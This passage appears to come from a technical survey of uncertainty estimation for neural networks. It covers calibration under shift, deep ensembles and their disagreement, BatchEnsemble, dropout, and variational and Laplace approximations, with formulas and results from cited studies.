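The three studies that report the direction of the error are more consistent than their ECE values suggest. In each, shift generally lowered accuracy by more than confidence. A model's overconfidence under shift equals its confidence minus its accuracy on clean data, plus the amount by which accuracy falls more than confidence. ConvNeXt began about 9 points underconfident on ImageNet and remained underconfident even under severe shift. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence also began about 9 points too low, but its accuracy then fell by 77 points, so starting underconfident made little difference.

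The severity of the shift therefore matters as much as the type of model. Corruption levels are not comparable between studies, because a cloud can hide everything needed to identify a scene, while mild blur leaves most of an object's shape visible. In Lehmann and colleagues' own results, motion blur at the third level left an average accuracy of 0.66, and 13 of the 16 networks had an ECE below 0.2. Sensor noise at the same level reduced accuracy to 0.15, and seven networks had an ECE above 0.6.

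The models were also trained differently. Developers trained the ImageNet models on a very large collection of similar photographs, then fine-tuned every layer. Lehmann and colleagues trained only the final classifier, so the features could not adapt to the task. They did not test whether full fine-tuning would reduce the overconfidence. The results on medical images suggest that pretraining may help less when the new images look very different from the pretraining images, although Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretrained models kept an advantage on medical tasks.

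Newer models still need correction on familiar data, but the correction may have to raise confidence rather than lower it. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so anyone applying temperature scaling should also compare mean confidence with accuracy. If a model is underconfident on clean data and will later receive noisy inputs, raising its confidence to match the clean data could worsen its calibration on the noisy inputs, unless some of the held-out examples contain that noise.

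## Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction adjust the output of one trained network, and both need held-out examples that resemble the inputs it will receive. An ensemble, which combines several networks trained for the same task, can express uncertainty without such examples. If two of the networks predict different classes for an input, at least one must be wrong. This warning is more useful if the networks tend to disagree on the inputs they get wrong.

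### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Create $M$ networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They recommend five.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently each time and using a proper scoring rule such as the log-likelihood.
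3. For a new input, average the probabilities that the networks predict:

$$\bar p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y\mid x)$$

Ensembles of decision trees often train each member on a random resample of the data. Neural networks trained this way did worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Starting each network from different random weights and shuffling the data gave enough variety without resampling. The original method also has an optional step that trains on slightly altered inputs, but on photos of house numbers this step helped less as the ensemble grew.

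For regression, each member predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, so the ensemble's prediction is a mixture of $M$ bell curves. The mixture's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The first sum is the average noise that the members predict, and the second is their disagreement. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. If both predict 12, the ensemble's variance is 1.

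A common shortcut is to train several networks that output only a point forecast and use the spread of their forecasts as the uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that also predicted a variance. The spread leaves out the noise in the data, so it can be close to zero where the data are noisy but the networks agree on the average.

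### Splitting the entropy

For classification, entropy takes the place of variance. The entropy of a prediction is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log p_k$$

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero for a certain prediction and $\log K$ for an even split over $K$ classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m) + I$$

The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the label by finding out which member to believe. It is zero when all members predict the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

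The table compares two pairs of members that both average to 50%.

| Members' probabilities for the class | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The members that predict 0.95 and 0.05 are each confident, but their predictions conflict. Labelled examples of similar inputs would show which is right, so the usual interpretation counts the 0.49 nats of mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The members that predict 0.50 all give the same uncertain prediction, so the usual interpretation counts all of their uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning that the input does not determine the answer. The averaged probability is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the individual predictions.

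### Why members should disagree on unfamiliar inputs

The members of an ensemble all train on the same examples, so they learn similar predictions where examples are plentiful. Elsewhere the training loss does not constrain their predictions, which depend partly on each member's random starting weights.

Background pixels that are zero in every training image are a simple case, because each member keeps its own random weights for them. Suppose two members each have a logit of 4 on a clean image, and noise in the background shifts one logit up by 6 and the other down by 6. One member is now more than 99.9% confident in the original class, and the other is 88% confident in the opposite class. Their average probability for the original class is 56%.

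Disagreement can also limit the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. Under the theorem, each member's confidence still approaches 100%, but the members may favour different classes. If three of five members choose one class and two choose another, the ensemble's confidence approaches 60%. If all five choose the same class, it approaches 100%, as it would for a single network.

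Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the argument by running networks trained on handwritten digits on images of letters. The entropy of the predictions on letters grew as they added members to the ensemble. The members' predictions agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. The ensemble's confidence thus depended on how much a letter resembled the training digits, which made it confident about the "I" even though the image was not a digit.

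### When every member makes the same mistake

Members can also agree because they share an architecture and a training set. If a hospital X-rayed its sickest patients with one particular machine, every member may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. They will then all make the same errors at a hospital that uses that machine for everyone. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement doesn't explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs. If the members converge to similar solutions, the estimated uncertainty is low even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

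Input noise can cause the same failure even when every member has learned the clean data perfectly. In the two-class example, every member would learn the same logit, $2x$, so each would give 98% confidence to a noisy reading for which the correct confidence is 73%. The mutual information is zero, and an ensemble of any size is as overconfident as one network. The members agree because the clean data determine the function they learn. The noise has changed how readings relate to labels, and varying the starting weights provides no information about that change.

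Noise in a real image probably shifts all the members' predictions in a common direction and also affects each member differently. Averaging corrects only the part of the error that differs between members.

Young makes a more general objection, using a version of the example in which a hidden bit determines the labels in a region without training data. Here the bit sets the probability of one label to either 0.05 or 0.95. An ensemble that represented this uncertainty correctly would have half its members at each value, giving the 0.49 nats calculated above. Young shows that if the training objective determines a single function, the members' disagreement shrinks to zero as training continues, even though the bit is still unknown. If the objective leaves the function partly undetermined, the disagreement reflects randomness left over from the starting weights. The correct amount of epistemic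 uncertainty doesn't determine how much the members disagree in either case. Practical ensembles fall between the two cases.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found such a collapse in networks that process data arranged as a graph, with separately trained members making nearly identical predictions. When the inputs shifted and errors grew, the ensemble's log-likelihood was less than 3% better than a single network's. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty had a better log-likelihood, so the ensemble showed less uncertainty than the data justified.

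Disagreement can still be a useful warning even if its size has no exact meaning. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles to predict El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in simulations from a climate model. When simulated climate change altered sea temperatures and winds, greater disagreement reliably went with larger forecast errors, but the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable.

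### The 2019 benchmark and later tests

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained residual networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over all the corrupted versions of each dataset.

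| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage was largest where corruption worsened calibration most, but in the mildest quarter of cases on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE. The ensemble was also the most accurate method on corrupted images.

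Ensembles did less well on other data. On a dataset of advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some of the category labels in the input with random ones. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097. In another test, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA received a mixture of those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Ensembles performed best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

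*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a different residual network. At the strongest level of corruption, a deep ensemble lowered ECE from 0.323 to 0.206, but it was still badly calibrated and its accuracy was only 57.5%. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treats deep ensembles as the standard for comparison, but notes that their advantage shrinks once the members are well calibrated.

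### Whether one larger network would do as well

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether an ensemble's advantage comes only from having several times as many weights as one member. They doubled the number of filters in each layer of a single network. Under medium and heavy corruption, the larger network was no more accurate or better calibrated than the original.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with single networks that did equally well on ordinary test images. A single wider network and an ensemble of four residual networks both had Brier scores of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected in the same way. Both also improved on a small single network for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

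Across 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images largely predicted accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. Ensembles had no extra advantage in log-likelihood, Brier score or calibration under shift, and combining different architectures did not help.

These findings are compatible with the 2019 benchmark. Doubling the filters may not bring a network up to the level of a ten-member ensemble, and Abe and colleagues show only that networks that do reach this level perform as well under shift. They also concede that such networks are not always easy to train, whereas averaging reliably improves almost any network.

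Their second objection concerns disagreement. They measured it by the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, which has an exact meaning for the Brier score:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{Brier}(p_m) - \text{Brier}(\bar p) = \text{variance of the members' probabilities}$$

For the members at 0.95 and 0.05, the two Brier scores are 0.005 and 1.805, which average 0.905. The ensemble scores 0.5, and the difference of 0.405 equals the variance. This result is the same whichever class is correct. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves the score on an input, compared with picking a member at random.

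Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement signals unfamiliarity separately from the individual members' uncertainty, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall. But when they compared shifted and familiar images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was a few percentage points at most or was not statistically significant. The members disagreed more under shift because each of them was uncertain more often, which their individual probabilities already showed.

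Zamyatin and colleagues report averages that fit this result. Mutual information made up 27% of their ensemble's total entropy on clean images, 30% on heavily corrupted ones and 33% on house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Both parts of the entropy rose several-fold, but their proportions changed little. For image classifiers, total entropy may therefore be nearly as good a warning as mutual information, and there is little evidence that splitting the entropy identifies the cause of the uncertainty.

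### Averaging lowers confidence

The most confident class may differ between members, so the ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{mk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_{mk}$$

Averaging the members' predictions usually lowers confidence and raises accuracy. Both changes lower confidence relative to accuracy, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident but tends to harm it if they are not. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2021) demonstrated this with residual networks trained on CIFAR-100.

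| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 |
| Ensemble of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 |

The temperature-scaled networks were almost calibrated, so their mean confidence was at most about 73%. The ensemble's mean confidence could not exceed that, but its accuracy was 78.4%, so it was underconfident by at least five points. Fitting one temperature after averaging corrected most of this underconfidence.

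Averaging can also worsen calibration on noisy inputs. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On test images with Gaussian noise, the single networks had an ECE of 0.066. Averaging raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.6% but also raised ECE to 0.151. Temperature scaling after averaging lowered ECE to 0.017. In the 2019 benchmark, by contrast, averaging improved calibration under corruption, probably because those networks were already overconfident. The pretrained image classifiers that are underconfident on clean images could respond more like the mixup networks, at least when the corruption is mild.

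Roschewitz and colleagues found in 2025 that ensembling was among the most effective ways to improve calibration under real shifts, whichever correction they combined it with. They got better results under shift by calibrating the members before averaging, whereas Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first. Calibrating first probably helps because it leaves the ensemble underconfident on familiar inputs, which offsets the overconfidence that shift produces. If so, the better order depends on how much shift the ensemble will face.

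### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and $M$ times as much memory to store. Training the networks in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Monte Carlo dropout also needs repeated runs for each prediction, but it stores only one network. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation or memory.

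Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Five members gave almost nine tenths of the improvement that ten gave, with half the computation. Ovadia and colleagues also found that five members gave most of the benefit on corrupted images.

Several methods try to get similar uncertainty estimates from shared weights or smaller members. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists batch, masked and packed ensembles as examples. BatchEnsemble gives all members one shared matrix of weights $W$ per layer, and each member $m$ rescales it with two short vectors of its own, $r_m$ and $s_m$:

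$$W_m = W \circ (r_m s_m^{\top})$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ becomes $W_{ij}\,r_{m,i}\,s_{m,j}$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten independent members need 10 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1 million shared weights plus 2,000 for each member, or 1.02 million in total. All members can also process an input together in a single batch.

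### BatchEnsemble on images

Zamyatin and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with methods that use more computing resources on CIFAR-10. The corrupted images in the table are at the strongest of five corruption levels.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted | Mutual information, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 55.8% | none |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 54.7% | 0.008 |
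| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 57.5% | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was hardly better than a single network, and its members almost never disagreed. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, four members of a BatchEnsemble had nearly identical weights and predictions, while the members of a deep ensemble differed in both.

The same paper offers a theoretical reason by proving that BatchEnsemble can produce only a vanishingly small fraction of the sets of weights open to independent networks. This is weak evidence on its own, because it would be true of almost any scheme that shares weights, and it does not show that the members must make the same predictions. The measured disagreement is stronger evidence, but the networks trained for only 75 epochs, while earlier experiments that reported good results for BatchEnsemble used larger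 networks and 250 to 375 epochs. Longer training or wider layers might let the members differ more.

### BatchEnsemble on tables and time series

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached a more favourable conclusion. On five data tables and two time series, BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles in accuracy and in the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and it usually did at least as well as Monte Carlo dropout. They used small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units for the tables, and ensembles of ten members.

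The time-series experiments used BatchEnsemble in a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network, to forecast five steps ahead. BatchEnsemble had the lowest forecast error and the best log-likelihood on both series, monthly US electricity production and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The calibration results were less clear, since the deep ensemble was slightly better on temperatures.

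The most informative test used California house prices. The researchers moved rows with extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test set. The table shows each method's average predicted variance and its mean squared error, which is calculated from the approximate errors the researchers reported.

| Method | Mean squared error under shift | Predicted variance under shift | Part due to disagreement |
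|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.29 | 0.226 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.03 | 0.111 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.03 | 0.417 | 0.386 |

The single network was severely overconfident, with errors more than six times as large as its predicted variance. Both ensembles were far more accurate but overestimated their errors, the deep ensemble by a factor of about 13. A few extreme predictions could account for much of this, because the table shows averages. Disagreement contributed only 0.001 to either ensemble's variance on unshifted data, so the members' predictions did spread apart on unfamiliar inputs. Unlike in the image classifiers, disagreement grew much more than the members' own uncertainty. A regression output has no upper limit, so the members' predictions can diverge far more than probabilities can.

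The test is less informative about milder shifts. When Blørstad and colleagues removed extreme values from a diabetes dataset in the same way, neither the errors nor the disagreement changed much. On several of the classification datasets, all the methods performed about equally well, so matching a deep ensemble there is weak evidence for BatchEnsemble.

They suggest that BatchEnsemble does worse on images because convolutional networks already reuse the same weights across an image, which may make it harder for members to differ. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the results on handwritten digits, where the network had no convolutions. The two studies also differ in network size, training time and type of data, so it is unclear which difference matters. Anyone considering BatchEnsemble for a new task can check whether its members make different predictions on noisy or shifted inputs.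 If they don't, the ensemble is unlikely to be any less overconfident than a single network.

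## Bayesian layers and what averaging over weights can repair

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of the few networks that training produced. Bayesian methods instead give every possible setting of the weights a probability that depends on the training data, and average the predictions of all settings in proportion to those probabilities.

### The posterior and the averaged prediction

The definition requires a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that states which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The usual choice is a bell curve centred on zero with the same variance $\sigma_0^2$ for every weight. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the probability that the network gives to the $N$ training labels, and the result is the posterior:

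$$p(w\mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

The prediction for a new input is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Ordinary training is a special case that keeps only one setting of the weights. Up to a constant, the log posterior is the log-likelihood minus a weight-decay penalty, $\sum_j w_j^2/(2\sigma_0^2)$. Training with weight decay therefore seeks the most probable setting, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and doesn't account for how many other settings fit almost as well.

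If the network in the two-class example has a single weight $w$ and logit $wx$, a wide prior and 100 clean training examples give a posterior that is roughly a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.39. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.04. At a reading of 2, averaging over the posterior gives a confidence of 97% with 100 examples and 98% with 10,000. The MAP estimate alone gives 98%.

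Averaging over the weights fails on noisy readings, as an ensemble does, because the clean data leave little doubt about the slope. It can help only where the training data leave the weights uncertain in a way that affects the prediction.

The integral over the weights has one dimension for each weight, so nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Practical methods use a simpler approximation to the posterior, and each approximation loses a different part of the uncertainty.

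### Variational layers

A variational layer replaces each weight with a bell curve that has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. Training adjusts these numbers as follows:

1. Draw a value for every weight, $w_j = \mu_j + s_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Compute the usual loss with the drawn weights.
3. Add a penalty for departing from the prior.
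4. Change each $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ in the direction that lowers the total.

To make a prediction, the network draws several sets of weights and averages their softmax outputs. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a single weight it equals

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{s_j} + \frac{s_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12$$

Fitting the data narrows a weight's distribution around a value that fits, and the penalty pulls the distribution back towards the prior. If a weight has no effect on the training loss, only the penalty acts on it, so the best distribution for that weight is the prior.

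The usual version treats the weights as independent (the mean-field approximation), which leaves out their correlations. Suppose a logit is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the two features are equal in every training example. The data then determine only the sum $w_1+w_2$. Let each weight have a prior variance of 1, and suppose the data fix the sum to within about 0.1. In the true posterior, the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.4. Independent distributions for the two weights can keep the sum nearly fixed only if both are narrow, so the best mean-field approximation gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.14. On an input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, which is unlike anything in training, the approximation understates the logit's standard deviation tenfold.

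*Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) shows a similar weakness on a curve-fitting problem with three separate clusters of data. Mean-field layers gave error bars about as wide between the clusters as on them, whereas an ensemble's error bars widened in the gaps. On a second, faster-varying curve, the mean-field network failed to fit the data at all.

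Mean-field layers did better on real tabular data. On a group of small regression datasets, they had the best-calibrated tails of five methods but the least accurate forecasts. On versions of these datasets designed to test predictions in gaps in the training data, they had a better log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout. The failure on the toy clusters therefore shows what the approximation can miss, but is not enough to predict how it will rank on a given dataset.

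### Monte Carlo dropout

During training, dropout switches off each unit with probability $r$ and divides the outputs of the surviving units by $1-r$, which keeps the average input to the next layer the same. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at test time, averages the probabilities from several runs and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that these runs approximate draws from a posterior. This interpretation made dropout the easiest Bayesian method to adopt, because many networks already contain it.

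A common objection is that the spread depends on the chosen dropout rate and need not shrink as training data accumulate. The algebra for a single output layer bears this out. If unit $j$ contributes $c_j$ to a logit, the logit under dropout has mean $\sum_j c_j$ and variance

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j c_j^2$$

With four units that contribute 1 each, the mean is 4. A dropout rate of 0.2 gives a variance of 1 and an averaged confidence of 97%, while a rate of 0.5 gives a variance of 4 and a confidence of 93%. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so the spread stays the same if more data leave the fitted contributions unchanged. In the one-weight example, by contrast, the posterior became ten times narrower when the data grew a hundredfold.

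Defenders of dropout can answer that training with it changes the contributions themselves. They can also point out that Concrete Dropout learns the rate from the data, and that anyone can choose the rate by log-likelihood on held-out examples. Both points make dropout more useful for softening predictions. But the spread still depends on tuning, so a large spread is weak evidence that the network lacks data for a particular input.

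Dropout also has the mean-field weakness in gaps between clusters of data. In the three-cluster test, Antorán and colleagues found that its error bars were about as wide between the clusters as on the data.

### A Laplace approximation on the last layer

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. It fits a bell curve to the peak of the posterior, using the curvature there to set the width: where the loss rises steeply the weights are well determined, and where it is flat they are not. In the last-layer version for two classes, the steps are:

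1. Keep every layer except the last fixed, so that the network turns an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$ and the logit is $\mu\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\mu$ holds the trained weights.
2. Over the training set, compute the curvature of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights,

$$H = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the first class on example $i$.

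3. Invert it to get the covariance matrix of the weights, $\Sigma = H^{-1}$.
4. For a new input, compute the logit's mean $m = \mu\cdot\phi(x)$ and variance $v = \phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x)$, and average the sigmoid over that bell curve.

In the one-weight case, each training example adds about 0.067 to the curvature. A hundred of them add 6.7, so the variance is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.39, the figure used above. Examples with confident predictions add little because their $p_i(1-p_i)$ is close to zero.

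The method ignores uncertainty about how the earlier layers compute their features, so feature collapse can still cause it to miss an unusual input. It also describes only one peak of the posterior, while separately trained networks can reach different peaks. But it requires no retraining.

### Why averaged confidence levels off

The sigmoid has no exact average over a bell curve, but a close approximation follows from replacing it with $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian variable and $\lambda^2 = \pi/8$. This choice gives both curves a slope of 1/4 at zero. By definition $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable $Z$ is at most $\lambda a$. If the logit $a$ is itself Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, then $Z-\lambda a$ is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1+\lambda^2 v$, so the average is exactly

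$$P(Z-\lambda a \le 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 v}}\right)$$

Swapping $\Phi$ back for the sigmoid gives

$$\text{averaged probability} \approx \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

For a logit with mean 4 and variance 12, the approximation gives 84%, and the exact average is 85%. The denominator is always positive, so the averaged probability is above one half exactly when the mean $m$ is above zero. The correction therefore lowers confidence without changing any predicted class, which Monte Carlo dropout does not guarantee.

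Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, used this formula to show what happens far from the training data, where the confidence of an ordinary ReLU network approaches 100%. Once an input moving away along a ray has crossed its last region boundary, the features grow in a straight line, $\phi(\alpha x) = \alpha a + b$. The mean logit then grows like $\alpha\,\mu\cdot a$. The variance is quadratic in the features, so it grows like $\alpha^2 a^{\top}\Sigma a$. In the formula, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the confidence tends to

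$$\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{|\mu\cdot a|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,a^{\top}\Sigma a}}\right) \;\le\; \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that $\Sigma$ gives to any direction. The bound holds because $|\mu\cdot a|$ is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|a\|$ and $a^{\top}\Sigma a$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|a\|^2$. It stays below 1 as long as the last layer has some uncertainty in every direction. The paper proves a similar bound for bell curves over all the layers, and neither result requires the bell curve to be a good approximation to the true posterior.

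The ratio of the two slopes determines how far the limit is below 1. If the mean logit rises by 1 per unit of distance and its standard deviation by 0.5, the limit is sigmoid(3.19), or about 96%. If the standard deviation rises by 2 instead, the limit is sigmoid(0.80), or 69%.

A confidence limit of 96% is still too high if the training data provide no information about the labels of distant inputs. If both classes are equally likely there, the network would be right half of the time and overconfident by 46 points. A system that accepts predictions above 95% would accept every sufficiently distant input along that ray.

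As in an ensemble, the exact average far from the data approaches the share of sampled networks that predict the first class (98% and 69% for the two cases above). With more training data, the sampled networks agree more, so this limit rises. In the one-weight example, it is already 99.97% with 100 training examples.

### A variance that grows faster

The remaining overconfidence comes from the variance growing no faster than the square of the mean. A follow-up by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traces this to the finite number of ReLU units, because far from the data the network has no more units left to switch on. Their method adds imaginary ReLU units, spaced evenly along each input direction, that switch on as the input moves away from the origin. Each has a random output weight with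 mean zero. As the spacing shrinks to zero, the sum of their weighted outputs becomes a Gaussian process whose variance at distance $x$ from the origin is $\sigma^2x^3/3$, where $\sigma^2$ sets its scale.

The added process has mean zero, so it does not change the predicted class. Its variance is negligible near the origin, where the training data lie once the inputs are centred and scaled, so it can be added to a trained Bayesian network without retraining. Far from the origin, the network's mean output grows like $\alpha$ and the square root in the formula grows like $\alpha^{1.5}$, so their ratio tends to zero and the confidence tends to 50%. With more than two classes, the probabilities become equal.

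The table applies the formula to a logit whose mean equals the distance and whose standard deviation is half the distance. The last column adds a cubic variance of $0.01\alpha^3$.

| Distance $\alpha$ | Single network | Quadratic variance | With added cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 93% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 62% |

The guarantee applies only in the limit, and with this scale the confidence is still 81% at a distance of 100. A larger $\sigma^2$ would lower the confidence at shorter distances but would also start to affect inputs near the training data. Distance between raw inputs is a poor guide for photographs, so the paper also proposes applying the same process to the network's internal features.

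### Tests of the Laplace approximation

Kristiadi and colleagues used images of uniform noise as the far-away inputs, with every pixel value multiplied by 100 or 2,000. For a network that separates the two most easily confused classes of CIFAR-10, the last-layer approximation lowered mean confidence on this noise from 98.9% to 50.6%. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. For a network that separates two handwritten digits, confidence on test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The two-class formula leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so a digit network that was close to calibrated before would be underconfident by about 20 points afterwards.

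This drawback depends on the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, and a larger value lowers confidence everywhere. The team tuned it for both high log-likelihood on held-out images and high entropy on uniform noise, so the tuning used the same kind of noise that is multiplied to make the far-away test inputs.

The theorem covers two classes, but the experiments also include networks with more than two. The table gives mean confidence in percent. The all-layer version approximates each layer's covariance matrix by a product of two smaller matrices.

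| Training data | Inputs | Ordinary | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test images | 99.2 | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| MNIST | Far noise | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | 97.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far noise | 98.7 | 17.4 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Test images | 81.2 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far noise | 99.5 | 5.9 | 37.1 |

The last-layer version worked very well on the two photograph datasets but failed on digits, where confidence on noise far from the training data stayed at 99.9%. A confidence limit below 1 can evidently be too close to 1 to make a practical difference.

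On more realistic inputs, averaging over weights mostly lowered confidence overall. When the CIFAR-10 network received photographs of house numbers, its mean confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC for telling them from CIFAR-10 images rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, compared with 0.961 for temperature scaling. The last-layer method was fast. It took 23 seconds to fit and 1.7 seconds to process the test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the all-layer version.

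### When a more faithful posterior does worse

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a closer approximation to the posterior handled corrupted inputs worse, the opposite of what we would expect if averaging over weights were the right way to express uncertainty. They sampled weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats a setting of the weights as a ball on a landscape whose low points are the probable settings. It repeatedly gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps and records where it ends up. Given enough time, the recorded settings follow the true posterior.

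Each sample took thousands of steps, and every step used the whole training set, so the team used small networks. Even these took hours on eight processors. The team drew 100 samples, discarded the first ten and averaged the predictions of the rest. They compared this average with an ordinary network trained with weight decay and with an ensemble of ten such networks.

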